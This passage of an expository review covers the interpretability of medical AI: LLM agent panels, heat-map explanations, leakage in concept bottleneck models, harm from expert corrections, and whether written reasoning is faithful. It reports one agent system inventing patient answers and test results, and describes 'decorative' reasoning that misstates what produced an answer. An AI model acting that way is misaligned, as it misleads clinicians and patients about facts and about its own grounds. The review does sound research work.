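Such systems can process far more text than a single model. Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, compared OpenManus with Llama-4, the language model it runs on. OpenManus plans its work in steps and uses tools such as a web browser, but does not use a panel of medical roles. On the same 862 hard questions, it raised accuracy from 23.2% to 30.3%, a statistically significant gain, but used 29,150 tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) per question, compared with 276 for Llama-4 alone. GPT-4.1, a different single model, scored 28.8% with 274 tokens, so choosing a better model gave most of the same improvement with about a hundredth of the tokens.

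In 214 simulated consultations, the best version of OpenManus reached the right diagnosis in 60.3%, against 51.4% for Llama-4 alone, but the difference was not significant. It used nearly twelve times as many tokens, and the average time per case rose from 32 to 69 seconds. That delay might be tolerable in a clinic, but made-up information in the extra steps was a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues compared the system's reasoning with the patient records and found 461 made-up items, which were either answers the patient never gave or results from tests nobody had requested. At least one occurred in 205 of the 214 consultations. A filter stopped 367 of them from entering the conversation as fact. The researchers could do this audit because the steps were readable, though the extra steps may also have led the system to make up more information. Accuracy did not differ significantly between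 the consultations affected by the unblocked items and the rest, so a false statement in the log does not necessarily mean the diagnosis is wrong.

All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the rankings may change. Better models could improve both panels and single models, so it isn't obvious how the gap between them would change.

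### Explaining an end-to-end model afterwards

If accuracy gives little reason to choose a panel, the case for one depends on being able to inspect its reasoning. But a developer can also keep the end-to-end model and use a separate method to explain each answer after the model produces it. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the regions that most affected the prediction. Some methods calculate how much the predicted probability would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the probability falls.

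Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation that perfectly matched the model's calculation would make the original model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a doctor can't tell whether her patient is in the other 10%. Rudin also objects that a heat map shows which part of an image the model used but not how the model used it. In her example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a husky looks much like the map of the evidence that the same picture shows a flute.

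Her remedy is to build models that people can follow from the start. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least for tables of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure. The claim is harder to defend for imaging, but the retinal study offers some support there. Its system would only partly meet her standard, though, because the second network is still a black box.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam raised similar doubts about medical AI in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). One of their examples is a heat map for a chest X-ray that a network classified as pneumonia. The bright area covers part of the lung, but also the edge of the heart and a major blood vessel. The network may have responded to the pneumonia, to the shape of the heart, or to some texture that the X-ray machine produced.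 A doctor who expects pneumonia will tend to assume the first. Ghassemi and her colleagues conclude that such explanations cannot justify trust in an individual decision, and that hospitals should rely instead on thorough testing of the model's performance.

Some heat maps have a more basic defect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones. Several heat-map methods still produced nearly the same picture, so their maps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Other methods passed the test.

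Defenders of end-to-end models can fairly reply that medicine often manages without explanations, as Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. On this view, a well-tested black box is better than a readable system that is less accurate. The image and hospital-record results in *MedAgentBoard* show that doctors can face this trade-off. But a trial measures how often a model is right on average, so a doctor who suspects a mistake about one patient needs other evidence.

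The other reply is that an imperfect explanation can still be useful to someone who treats it as a clue. Alex DeGrave and colleagues, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), used heat maps and other methods to show that networks relied partly on markings at the edges of the films, which differed between image sources. The researchers could look for a pattern across many films and then test it by experiment, which a doctor with one film and a few minutes can't do. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that developers and auditors can use explanations this way.

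A named output gives the clinician a specific finding to check, which a heat map does not. In the case of the breathless woman, a heat map would probably have highlighted the shadowing in her lungs whether the network had classified it as fluid or as inflammation, and the diagnosis depended on which it was. "Fluid in both lungs" specifies one of the two, so the clinician can check it, provided that the phrase describes what the network actually measured.

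## Whether an output means what its name says

Concept bottleneck models make it easiest to test whether an output describes what the network measured, because developers train them on images that people have labelled with the concepts. A researcher can compare each score with its label and calculate whether the score contains information that the label lacks.

### Training the two halves

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns the input x into concept scores, c = g(x). The second, f, turns the scores into an answer, y = f(c). In the knee model, g returns ten concept scores and f turns them into a severity grade. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compared three ways to train the pair:

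- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the images, and f learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own concept labels. Only when the model is in use does f have to work from g's scores.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores. The two networks of the retinal system learned in this order.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, and training minimises the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets g bend the concepts to improve the answer. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network.

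The table gives the errors on knee radiographs and on a second task, identifying bird species in photographs. The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical distance from the correct value.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% |
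| End-to-end | 0.441 | none | 17.5% |

The knee models lost no accuracy, probably because radiologists use the same ten features to assign the grade, so the list left out little that mattered. Every version of the bird model lost accuracy, though joint training recovered most of the loss. The paper suggests that the joint model may modify the concepts to improve its final prediction. A "wing colour" score modified in this way would no longer measure only wing colour.

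### How a score can carry the diagnosis

Concept scores are usually "soft", meaning they are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), explain the resulting risk, called leakage, with a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the concepts cannot separate them. But g can score fur slightly above tail when it recognises a cat, and tail slightly above fur when it recognises a dog. The second part then learns to name the animal correctly by comparing the two scores.

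A medical version shows how small the shift can be. Suppose a clinic has mammograms of 100 malignant and 100 benign breast lumps, and the model's only concept is "irregular margin". Sixty lumps in each group have an irregular margin, so here the concept doesn't help predict the diagnosis. Dense tissue also hides the edge of every lump, so the best g can do is score each one 0.60, and f is then right half the time.

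However, g can detect specks of calcium, which here appear in every malignant lump and in no benign one. If g gives malignant lumps an irregular-margin score of 0.62 and benign ones 0.58, f can diagnose all 200 correctly with a cut-off of 0.60. A doctor who reads "irregular margin, 0.62" cannot tell that the score also indicates calcium.

Joint training rewards this. Log loss, a common measure of error for probabilities, is −ln(p) when the model gave probability p to what turned out to be true. Moving the scores from 0.60 to 0.62 and 0.58 raises the average log loss on the concept from 0.6730 to 0.6738, while the loss on the diagnosis can fall from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, almost to zero. The shift would therefore lower the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, were above about 800. A smaller shift would raise the concept loss even less. *Concept Bottleneck Models*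 used a λ of 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds.

Sequential training does not reward g for encoding the diagnosis in its scores, but leakage can still occur. If calcium often accompanied irregular margins in the training images, g might give a higher score for irregular margins when calcium is present, and f would learn to use the difference. Independent training prevents f from learning this pattern because it trains f on the true labels instead of g's scores.

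### Measuring leakage

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage about the answer with a formula from earlier work:

task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the model's score, c is the true concept label and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the scores. In the mammogram example, the true margin provides no information about the diagnosis, the score provides one bit, and H(y) is one bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion formula compares concepts in pairs and detects when two scores share more information than the true labels do.

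Moreau and colleagues describe a model that scored news articles for "athletic performance". Sports stories scored highest, as they should. But early in training, the score also separated stories about food, music and technology from one another, although the differences between those topics have nothing to do with athletics.

The formula's result depends on the quality of the concept labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets most used in research on these models. For a collection of 224,316 chest films, they list annotation errors, missing values and findings that depend on the reader's judgement. Random errors in the labels lower I(c; y), so a network that read the films better than the annotators could appear to leak. A score that tracked how irregular a margin was could also appear to leak if the label recorded only yes or no.

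Skirzyński and colleagues also use a test that needs no concept labels. They replace each score with the model's own yes or no, counting anything above 0.5 as yes, and rerun the second part, f. The model's stated findings stay the same, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that f was relying on information in the decimals. In the mammogram example, 0.62 and 0.58 both become yes, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. They ran the test on pictures of fictional robots, where they controlled which features determined the answer. Most models whose concepts or labels came from automated tools lost accuracy, and they report the same drop on two real datasets.

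Part of such a drop may reflect the loss of legitimate information about uncertainty, because rounding turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into yes. The test can also miss a serious fault. If a "fluid" score responds to a portable X-ray machine instead of the lungs, it may change from a clear no to a clear yes, and rounding would not remove that error.

### Reducing leakage and paying for it

The most direct remedy is to use "hard" concepts, which means that f learns from true concept labels and accepts only yes-or-no inputs. Havasi and colleagues point out that the model then can't use information missing from the concept list, and that it ignores connections between concepts, so it may give some probability to an animal with both fur and scales. They address the second problem by predicting the concepts one at a time, basing each prediction partly on the earlier ones.

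For the first problem they add a side channel, a few extra yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself and that nobody has named. The second part can then use information missing from the list without hiding it inside the named concepts. The side channel also provides an estimate of how complete the list is:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

This is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain. A value of 1 means the named concepts are sufficient, and a low value means the model must rely on something unnamed to be accurate.

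Avoiding leakage reduces accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. In Moreau and colleagues' experiments, independent training gave 97.3% accuracy on news articles, compared with 98.5% for a network with no bottleneck. On photographs of 15 bird species, it gave only 66.2%, compared with 91.3%.

The paper's method adds the measured leakage to the error that training minimises. In a test on the news articles, this penalty cut average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. The method also gives f a more flexible form, because when f is too simple, g ends up doing part of f's computation. On birds, the complete method reached 79.3% accuracy, much better than independent training but 12 points below the network with no bottleneck. None of these tasks was medical. Software also produced the news concept labels, so the penalty could only bring the concept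 scores into line with the software's labels.

### Ventricles of two millilitres

An output can also fail to mean what its name says because training never required it to. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, studied ultrasound videos of the heart. They wanted to predict the ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat:

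ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − emptied volume) / full volume

Their network estimated the two volumes from each video, and the formula gave the answer from those volumes alone. They trained the network on 7,460 videos and tested it on 1,276 others.

When training rewarded only a correct ejection fraction, the network's average error was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for a network that predicted the ejection fraction directly. But the first network put every full volume between 1.6 and 2.0 mL, while the true full volumes averaged 91.6 mL, with a standard deviation of 45.7 mL.

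This happens because the ejection fraction depends only on the ratio of the two volumes. A ventricle that goes from 120 mL to 60 mL has an ejection fraction of 50%, and so does one that goes from 2 mL to 1 mL. Longer training or a larger network would not help, because both pairs of volumes give the same error. Han and Kim therefore also trained the network on the error in millilitres. The average error in the full volume fell from 89.8 to 25.8 mL, but the error in the ejection fraction rose to 7.3 points. The predicted volumes still varied only about half as much as the real ones, and the researchers could not establish why.

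Han and Kim call this the opposite of leakage because the volumes carry too little information instead of too much. They are right about information on physical size, but the emptied volume may have carried too much information about the ejection fraction. The full volume hardly changed from patient to patient, so most of the variation in the predicted ejection fraction probably came from the emptied volume, which would make the emptied volume little more than a relabeled ejection fraction.

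They also warn that concept accuracy can conceal the problem when the measure ignores scale. In an earlier design, they penalised errors in the ratio of the volumes. This turned out to be algebraically identical to penalising errors in the ejection fraction, and the normalised concept error stayed low throughout. Anyone who calculated the average error in millilitres would have seen the problem, because it was 89.8 mL on ventricles that average 91.6 mL. A cardiologist would also notice a ventricle of 2 mL. But a network trained this way could equally well produce volumes that were all 30% too large, which would look plausible and still give the right ejection fraction.

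The data came from one institution, and Han and Kim trained each version only two or three times. None of their models was very accurate. For comparison, guessing the same value for every patient gave an error of 9.1 points, and an established video network had an error of 4.8. The logical argument about ratios doesn't depend on these limitations, but the small loss of accuracy might differ in a stronger model.

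### TRACE and its two guarantees

Developers sometimes try to rule out leakage through a model's design. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Doctors compare scans from two dates and use the RANO criteria to classify the change as complete response, partial response, stable disease or progression. The model estimates the tumour's size on both scans, then uses fixed formulas to calculate the percentage change and apply the RANO thresholds. For example, growth in volume of 40% or more counts as progression. A final network uses these results, the time between scans and a flag for new tumours to choose one of the four categories.

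The paper offers two formal guarantees. First, the images have no further influence on the answer once the values in the bottleneck are fixed. Second, if a doctor corrects a tumour measurement, every quantity calculated from it changes to match, so the system cannot show a corrected volume beside an outdated percentage.

The strength of the first guarantee depends on what counts as a value in the bottleneck. For each measurement, the network computes a list of numbers called an embedding. It displays a weighted sum of that list but passes the whole embedding to the final network. Suppose an embedding had two numbers and the displayed volume used only the first. The embeddings (40, 3) and (40, −3) would both appear on the screen as 40 cm³, yet the final network could treat them differently. Tarek and colleagues acknowledge that the embeddings "may carry residual information beyond the scalar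 concept value". Their proof therefore rules out a direct path from the image to the answer, but information the doctor doesn't see could still reach the final network through the embeddings.

TRACE had an F1 score of 0.477 on 361 pairs of scans, averaged over the four categories, while published models without readable concepts scored between 0.50 and 0.62. Applying the RANO thresholds directly to the reference measurements, with no final network, gave a score of only 0.346. TRACE scored higher even though it had to estimate the measurements itself.

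Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts who labelled the scans considered things the measurements omit, such as steroid treatment and the patient's clinical decline, and that the final network captures some of this. The network may also have learned better thresholds, used the time between scans, or picked up extra information from the embeddings. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but testing a version whose final network received only the displayed numbers would help.

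The reference volumes come from tumour outlines drawn by software, and TRACE receives those same outlines as part of its input. A short program could measure the volume directly from the outlines, without an embedding.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

Concept lists are rarely complete, as the gap between the RANO rules and the experts' labels illustrates. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that researchers should stop treating all leakage as a fault. Nobody can name every relevant concept in advance, and labelling every image with all of them is expensive. A model with no leakage cannot use what the list omits, so it will be less accurate, and few hospitals would accept lower accuracy in exchange for readable outputs.

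The paper defines leakage as "benign" if the leaked part contains the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and if a correction can replace the information about each named concept without disturbing the rest of the model's representation. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that penalises wrong answers when the model is given the true value of every named concept.

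The main example is a bird-identification task with only 22 named attributes. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained, non-leaky model that had only the named attributes. Both were almost equally good at recognising the attributes. Of the five values with the most weight for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two separately trained copies of the non-leaky model. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.0.

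This is good evidence that a leaky model can keep using its named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that a reader can follow the model's reasoning. The comparison counts only the five largest weights, and hundreds of smaller ones may add up to more. The accuracy gain suggests that the unnamed values contributed heavily to the model's predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse the prediction with the truth. If f uses only the named concepts, those concepts fully account for the model's answer, even when it is wrong, though they don't explain why the patient has the disease.

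Leakage doesn't automatically supply a missing concept either. In one of Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiments, the concept list left out some types of foot that appeared in the test. Even after the researchers corrected every listed concept, a standard concept bottleneck model classified 77% of the robots with unlisted feet correctly, compared with 92% of the others. They also tried three designs that let extra image information through, but with the same corrections, none beat an end-to-end network. One design encoded the missing foot shape but hardly used it.

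Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges limits to this defence. Some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete. The paper also sets aside the worry that leaked information may be a shortcut, such as a background feature that happens to coincide with the right answer in the training data. Shortcuts matter more in a hospital than in bird identification, where they lead to a few wrong names. In a hospital, the unnamed information might be a subtle sign of disease that no one has thought to list, or it might be the make of the scanner, and the accuracy measured at that hospital would look the same either way.

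### Reading a correct but leaky output

Suppose a doctor sees "irregular margin, 0.62" above a diagnosis of cancer, and a better scan shows that the lump's margin is irregular. The scan confirms a fact about the patient but not the system's grounds for the diagnosis, which in the invented clinic were specks of calcium. If the calcium were harmless this time, the diagnosis could be wrong even though every intermediate output on her screen was correct.

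She can still treat the output as a finding in its own right and use her own knowledge of the disease to judge whether it supports the diagnosis. If the listed findings would not persuade her without the system's conclusion, she has reason to investigate further. It is also still worth catching a plainly false output, although replacing it may not fix the answer. The experiments on correction help explain why.

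Developers could make the doctor's task easier by keeping information that the named concepts don't cover in a separate side channel. Havasi and colleagues' design can make a prediction with or without this channel, so a screen could show both. If a patient's result changed from malignant to benign when the side channel was left out, the doctor would know that the diagnosis depended on something outside the list of concepts.

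## Whether correcting an output corrects the answer

The second of the six conditions is that the final answer depends on the intermediate outputs. In a concept bottleneck model, researchers can test this by replacing a wrong concept score with the true value and letting the model recompute the diagnosis. If the model uses the concept as its name suggests, the diagnosis should usually improve. But correcting a score can also turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one, even in a model with no leakage.

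### Two errors that cancel out

Suppose a model predicts breast cancer from two ultrasound findings. A is 1 if the lump has a spiky margin, and B is 1 if it casts a shadow on the tissue behind it. The malignancy score is −1 + 3A + 2B, and the probability of cancer is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

A patient with cancer has a lump with a spiky margin and no shadow. The model gets both findings wrong.

| What the radiologist corrects | A | B | Score | Probability of cancer | Log loss |
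|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 4 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is lowest when the model is confident and right.

A radiologist who notices only that there is no shadow will correct B, and the system will then rate the lump as probably benign. Her correction is accurate, but it removes an error that had been making up for the missed margin. On her screen, the result looks the same as if she had caught a false alarm.

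In the last two rows, where A is already right, correcting B has a different effect: it lowers the probability of cancer from 98% to 88%, even though this patient has cancer. The drop is still reasonable, because the absence of a shadow is real evidence against cancer.

### Simulated corrections

Most experiments simulate the expert with a program that compares the model's concepts with experts' labels and overwrites the wrong ones. When Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) did this in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, the AUROC for cancer diagnosis rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications, and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules. For the nodules, both the findings and the malignancy labels came mainly from radiologists' ratings of the same scans, so some of the gain may reflect closer agreement with the raters, who could be wrong about the nodule.

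Ma and Gilhuijs acknowledge that their test assumes someone already knows which findings are wrong. The test also corrects all the wrong findings at once, so it would not detect the danger described in the second row of the table above.

Another study design cannot detect whether corrections cause harm. *NeRD* (2026) describes a system that writes out its reasoning about skin lesions as statements about named concepts. The researchers corrected the statements only in 73 cases where the diagnosis was wrong, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8%. The paper compares this to clinicians reviewing flagged cases, but in a real clinic some of the flagged cases would have correct diagnoses, and a correction could make those wrong.

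In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections on bird photographs fixed 60.67% of the wrong answers and made 9.92% of the right ones wrong. The net gain was 388 images, which works out to about 830 answers fixed and 440 spoiled. Developers of clinical systems should report both numbers, because a hospital may not accept one newly missed cancer in exchange for one the system no longer misses.

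### How far to move a score

The size of a correction also matters. Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, built a model around five findings from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast images. They corrected wrong findings by changing the score so that the right value had a probability of either 0.51 (a minimal correction) or 0.99 (a maximal one). The table shows the AUROC for cancer with three versions of the final step.

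| Final step | No correction | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Nonlinear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Nonlinear, with a side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

Maximal correction made all three versions worse. Bunnell and colleagues think this is because the final step was trained on soft scores rather than such extreme values. A doctor who clicks "yes" presumably expects maximal correction, so the most natural interface could make the model worse. The abstract says that correction raised performance from 0.876 to 0.885, but 0.876 appears to be the score of a separate model that used no concepts.

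Developers could convert an expert's click into a value within the model's usual range. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, set a corrected concept to the 5th or 95th percentile of the model's own training scores. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) lets the expert enter a probability instead of a yes or no, which would suit findings on which experts disagree. Two radiologists read the same lumps for Bunnell's team. Their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the margin but only 0.31 for the appearance of the tissue behind the lump, so the "true" value of the second finding depends heavily on who reads the scan.

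### Harm from partial corrections

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, give the problem a formal definition. Let R(S) be the model's average loss after an expert sets the concepts in a group S to their true values, and R(∅) its average loss before any correction. Then

harm(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

A positive value means that the correction makes predictions worse on average. This is endpoint harm if S contains every named concept and partial harm if it contains only some. Partial harm matters more in practice because few doctors will check every output. Since these are averages, the woman with two offsetting errors would not by herself make correcting B harmful in this sense.

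The paper also tests Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, which it calls sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the unnamed values supply what the named concepts lack, and localisation means that the information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, while correcting a concept to its true value still increases the loss by an arbitrarily large amount.

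This is possible because a correction changes the named concept but leaves the unnamed values unchanged. The final step may then receive a combination that did not occur in training, and neither condition restricts how the final step handles it. The proof uses a specially constructed example, so it shows that the two conditions offer no guarantee, but not that ordinary models fail this badly.

The paper proposes a stricter requirement, that correcting one more concept should never increase the average loss. To encourage this, training picks a random group of concepts to correct, corrects one more, and penalises any increase in loss:

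penalty = average of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

Verghese and colleagues combined this penalty with an endpoint objective, which rewards a good answer once every named concept is correct. They tested both on bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction for each list. With the endpoint objective alone, full correction helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the result was at some point worse than with no correction. Adding the penalty reduced this to 51.4% and barely changed accuracy, which was 78.1% with the penalty and 78.2% without it.

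The 91.2% makes the harm look worse than it is, because it counts even minute increases in average loss. The largest increase along the sampled orders averaged 0.0054 with the endpoint objective and 0.0004 with the penalty. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what determines the species. The study included no clinical data, but this is a bad sign for medicine, where concept lists are rarely complete.

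Marcou and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which correcting one concept also updates related concepts and the unnamed values. With two related scores, correcting the first moves the second by the size of the correction multiplied by the scores' covariance and divided by the variance of the first. If the breast model had learned that it tends to miss spiky margins when it wrongly reports shadows, removing the shadow would also raise the score for a spiky margin. However, a doctor's mistaken correction could also change outputs she never touched. So far the evidence for this method comes from birds and other animals.

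### Less harm and less help

A model that ignored every correction would have no correction harm, and it would be useless to a doctor who wanted to fix an answer. A model can also appear less harmful because its uncorrected predictions are worse, which leaves corrections less to spoil. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, therefore divide the effect of corrections into two parts. Harm is the average increase in log loss, counting cases that improve as zero. Useful gain is the average decrease, counting cases that get worse as zero. It follows that

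loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

They applied this to three collections of breast ultrasound images, in which experts had labelled six findings. They trained each model to minimise either the average loss over the possible corrections of an image (mean-case training) or the largest loss (worst-case training). They trained on every combination of the three collections and evaluated each resulting pair of models on all three, which gave 21 comparisons.

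Worst-case training reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced useful gain more, so log loss after correction was higher every time. The table shows the comparisons whose training and test images came from the same collection.

| Collection | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital images | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI647 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
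| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

A rise of 0.034 is modest, equivalent to the probability of the true answer falling from 70% to about 68%. The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies.

Lai and colleagues started both models from the mean-case model's prediction to isolate the response to corrections. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it tests a hybrid that no hospital would use. The worst-case models ranked patients slightly better on all three collections when each model used its own starting prediction and received no corrections. In another test on BUS-BRA, with the size of the responses matched, the result reversed when both models started from the worst-case model's prediction.

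The more serious limitation is that the models recognised the findings poorly. On BUS-BRA, they did worse on all six than a program that always gave the most common value. They got the lump's margin right 27% of the time, compared with 60% for that program. When Lai and colleagues grouped cases by how many findings the mean-case model had right, worst-case training did clear net harm only in the groups with weaker predictions. In the best group, where about 88% of the findings were right, the difference was inconclusive. A separate test on 146 reserved cases pointed in the same direction as the main result but was also inconclusive. The main result may therefore not apply to a model that reads scans well.

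Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment, and their results weaken the case for the penalty on harmful steps. The penalty again made harmful orders much less common, but it also raised log loss for all 80 concept lists, and nearly all of that increase was present before any correction. They then shrank the response to each correction in the models trained without the penalty, typically to 13% of its normal size. This reduced the largest partial harm as much as the penalty did and gave a lower log loss, although the penalty still left fewer orders with any harm.

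One possible reason is that the penalty applies to each image separately. After training, 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images came from steps that reduced the average loss over all images. Correcting B after A in the breast example could be such a step, because it uses the evidence properly but makes the prediction worse for one patient. Penalizing such steps teaches the model to disregard good evidence.

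### Poor images and mistaken experts

Doctors have most reason to correct a system when the image is poor or unfamiliar. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added speckled noise to test photographs of birds, animals and faces. In several models that let information outside the named concepts reach the final step, accuracy remained well below its level on clean images even after the researchers corrected every concept. The corrections did not remove the other information, which still came from the noisy image.

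An ordinary concept bottleneck model avoids this, because once an expert has replaced every score, the final step receives the same numbers for a noisy image as for a clean one. But with only a quarter of the bird concepts, it identified 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for one of the leaky models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM, which reduces the influence of unnamed information when the model is unsure of a concept. MixCEM responded better to corrections on noisy images than the other leaky models, though it didn't always recover its full accuracy. It also can't help much if the expert can't make out the finding either.

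Experts also make mistakes, and a model that depends strongly on its concepts will pass those mistakes on to the answer. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models more responsive to true corrections also lost more from false ones. Meeting the second condition therefore gives a doctor's judgement more influence on the answer, whether the doctor is right or wrong.

Errors in the training labels also make corrections less effective. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped labels in bird and animal photograph datasets. A few false corrections reduced accuracy much more in models trained on flawed labels than in those trained on clean ones. On birds, correcting every concept gave 99.8% accuracy after clean training but only 53.1% when 40% of the labels were wrong, below the clean model's 74.3% with no corrections. With 10%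 of labels wrong, full correction still reached 98.4%. These percentages may not carry over to hospitals, where labelling errors are unlikely to be random because readers tend to disagree about the same difficult findings.

Few experiments have used real experts. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten skin images using a concept model. Seven made 93 changes to the concepts between them. The researchers classed 48 as attempts to correct an error and 45 as adjustments, which included trying out values to see what the model would do. Only 14 of the 93 changed the model's answer. All 12 clinicians saw the concepts, so their results can't show whether the concepts helped. In the paper's larger study, lay people playing blackjack agreed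 more with a model that showed its concepts than with one that showed only its suggested move, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### When an editable output is a safety feature

A developer who presents editable outputs as a safety feature should have to show that they make the final answer safer when doctors use them. At a minimum, that requires the following evidence:

- Results for corrections of one or two outputs, chosen the way a doctor would choose them, as well as for full correction.
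- The number of wrong answers rescued and right answers spoiled, counted over all patients, with missed diagnoses and false alarms listed separately.
- The model's loss before and after correction, so that a weak response or a poor starting prediction cannot pass for safety.
- Tests with the values that the real interface enters, on poor scans and scans from unfamiliar machines, and with some deliberately false corrections.
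- A trial in which clinicians do not know which outputs are wrong, compared with clinicians who can only accept or overrule the final answer.

None of the studies described here provides all of this. The last comparison matters because a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis can already overrule it. The radiologist who removed the false shadow would have done better to judge the lump herself than to correct the output.

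## Whether written specialist reasoning drives the final answer

A concept score is a number, so a researcher can overwrite it and see whether the diagnosis changes. A language-model specialist returns prose, which is usually read by another language model. That second model may use the specialist's argument, take only its conclusion, or work out its own answer from the case. A doctor can't tell from the specialist's prose which of these happened.

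### Faithful, plausible and correct

An answer is correct if it is true of the patient. Reasoning is plausible if it would persuade a competent reader, and faithful to the degree that it produced the answer. If a panel takes "heart failure" from the breathless woman's referral letter but cites her age and the shadows on the film, its reasoning is plausible but unfaithful, whether or not the diagnosis is correct. A faithful account of a bad argument would be more useful to her doctor, who could find and fix the bad step.

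Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't cause the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did cause it. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check the answer, but correcting the reasoning won't correct the answer.

Grading a model's written reasoning cannot show whether that reasoning drove the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in them, because a checklist can verify what the reasoning states but not why the model stated it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate three commercial models' answers to 30 questions from patients. The physicians flagged made-up facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. They scored qualities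 such as logic, accuracy and completeness, which concern plausibility and correctness, although the abstract presents the ratings as assessments of faithfulness.

### Planting a hint

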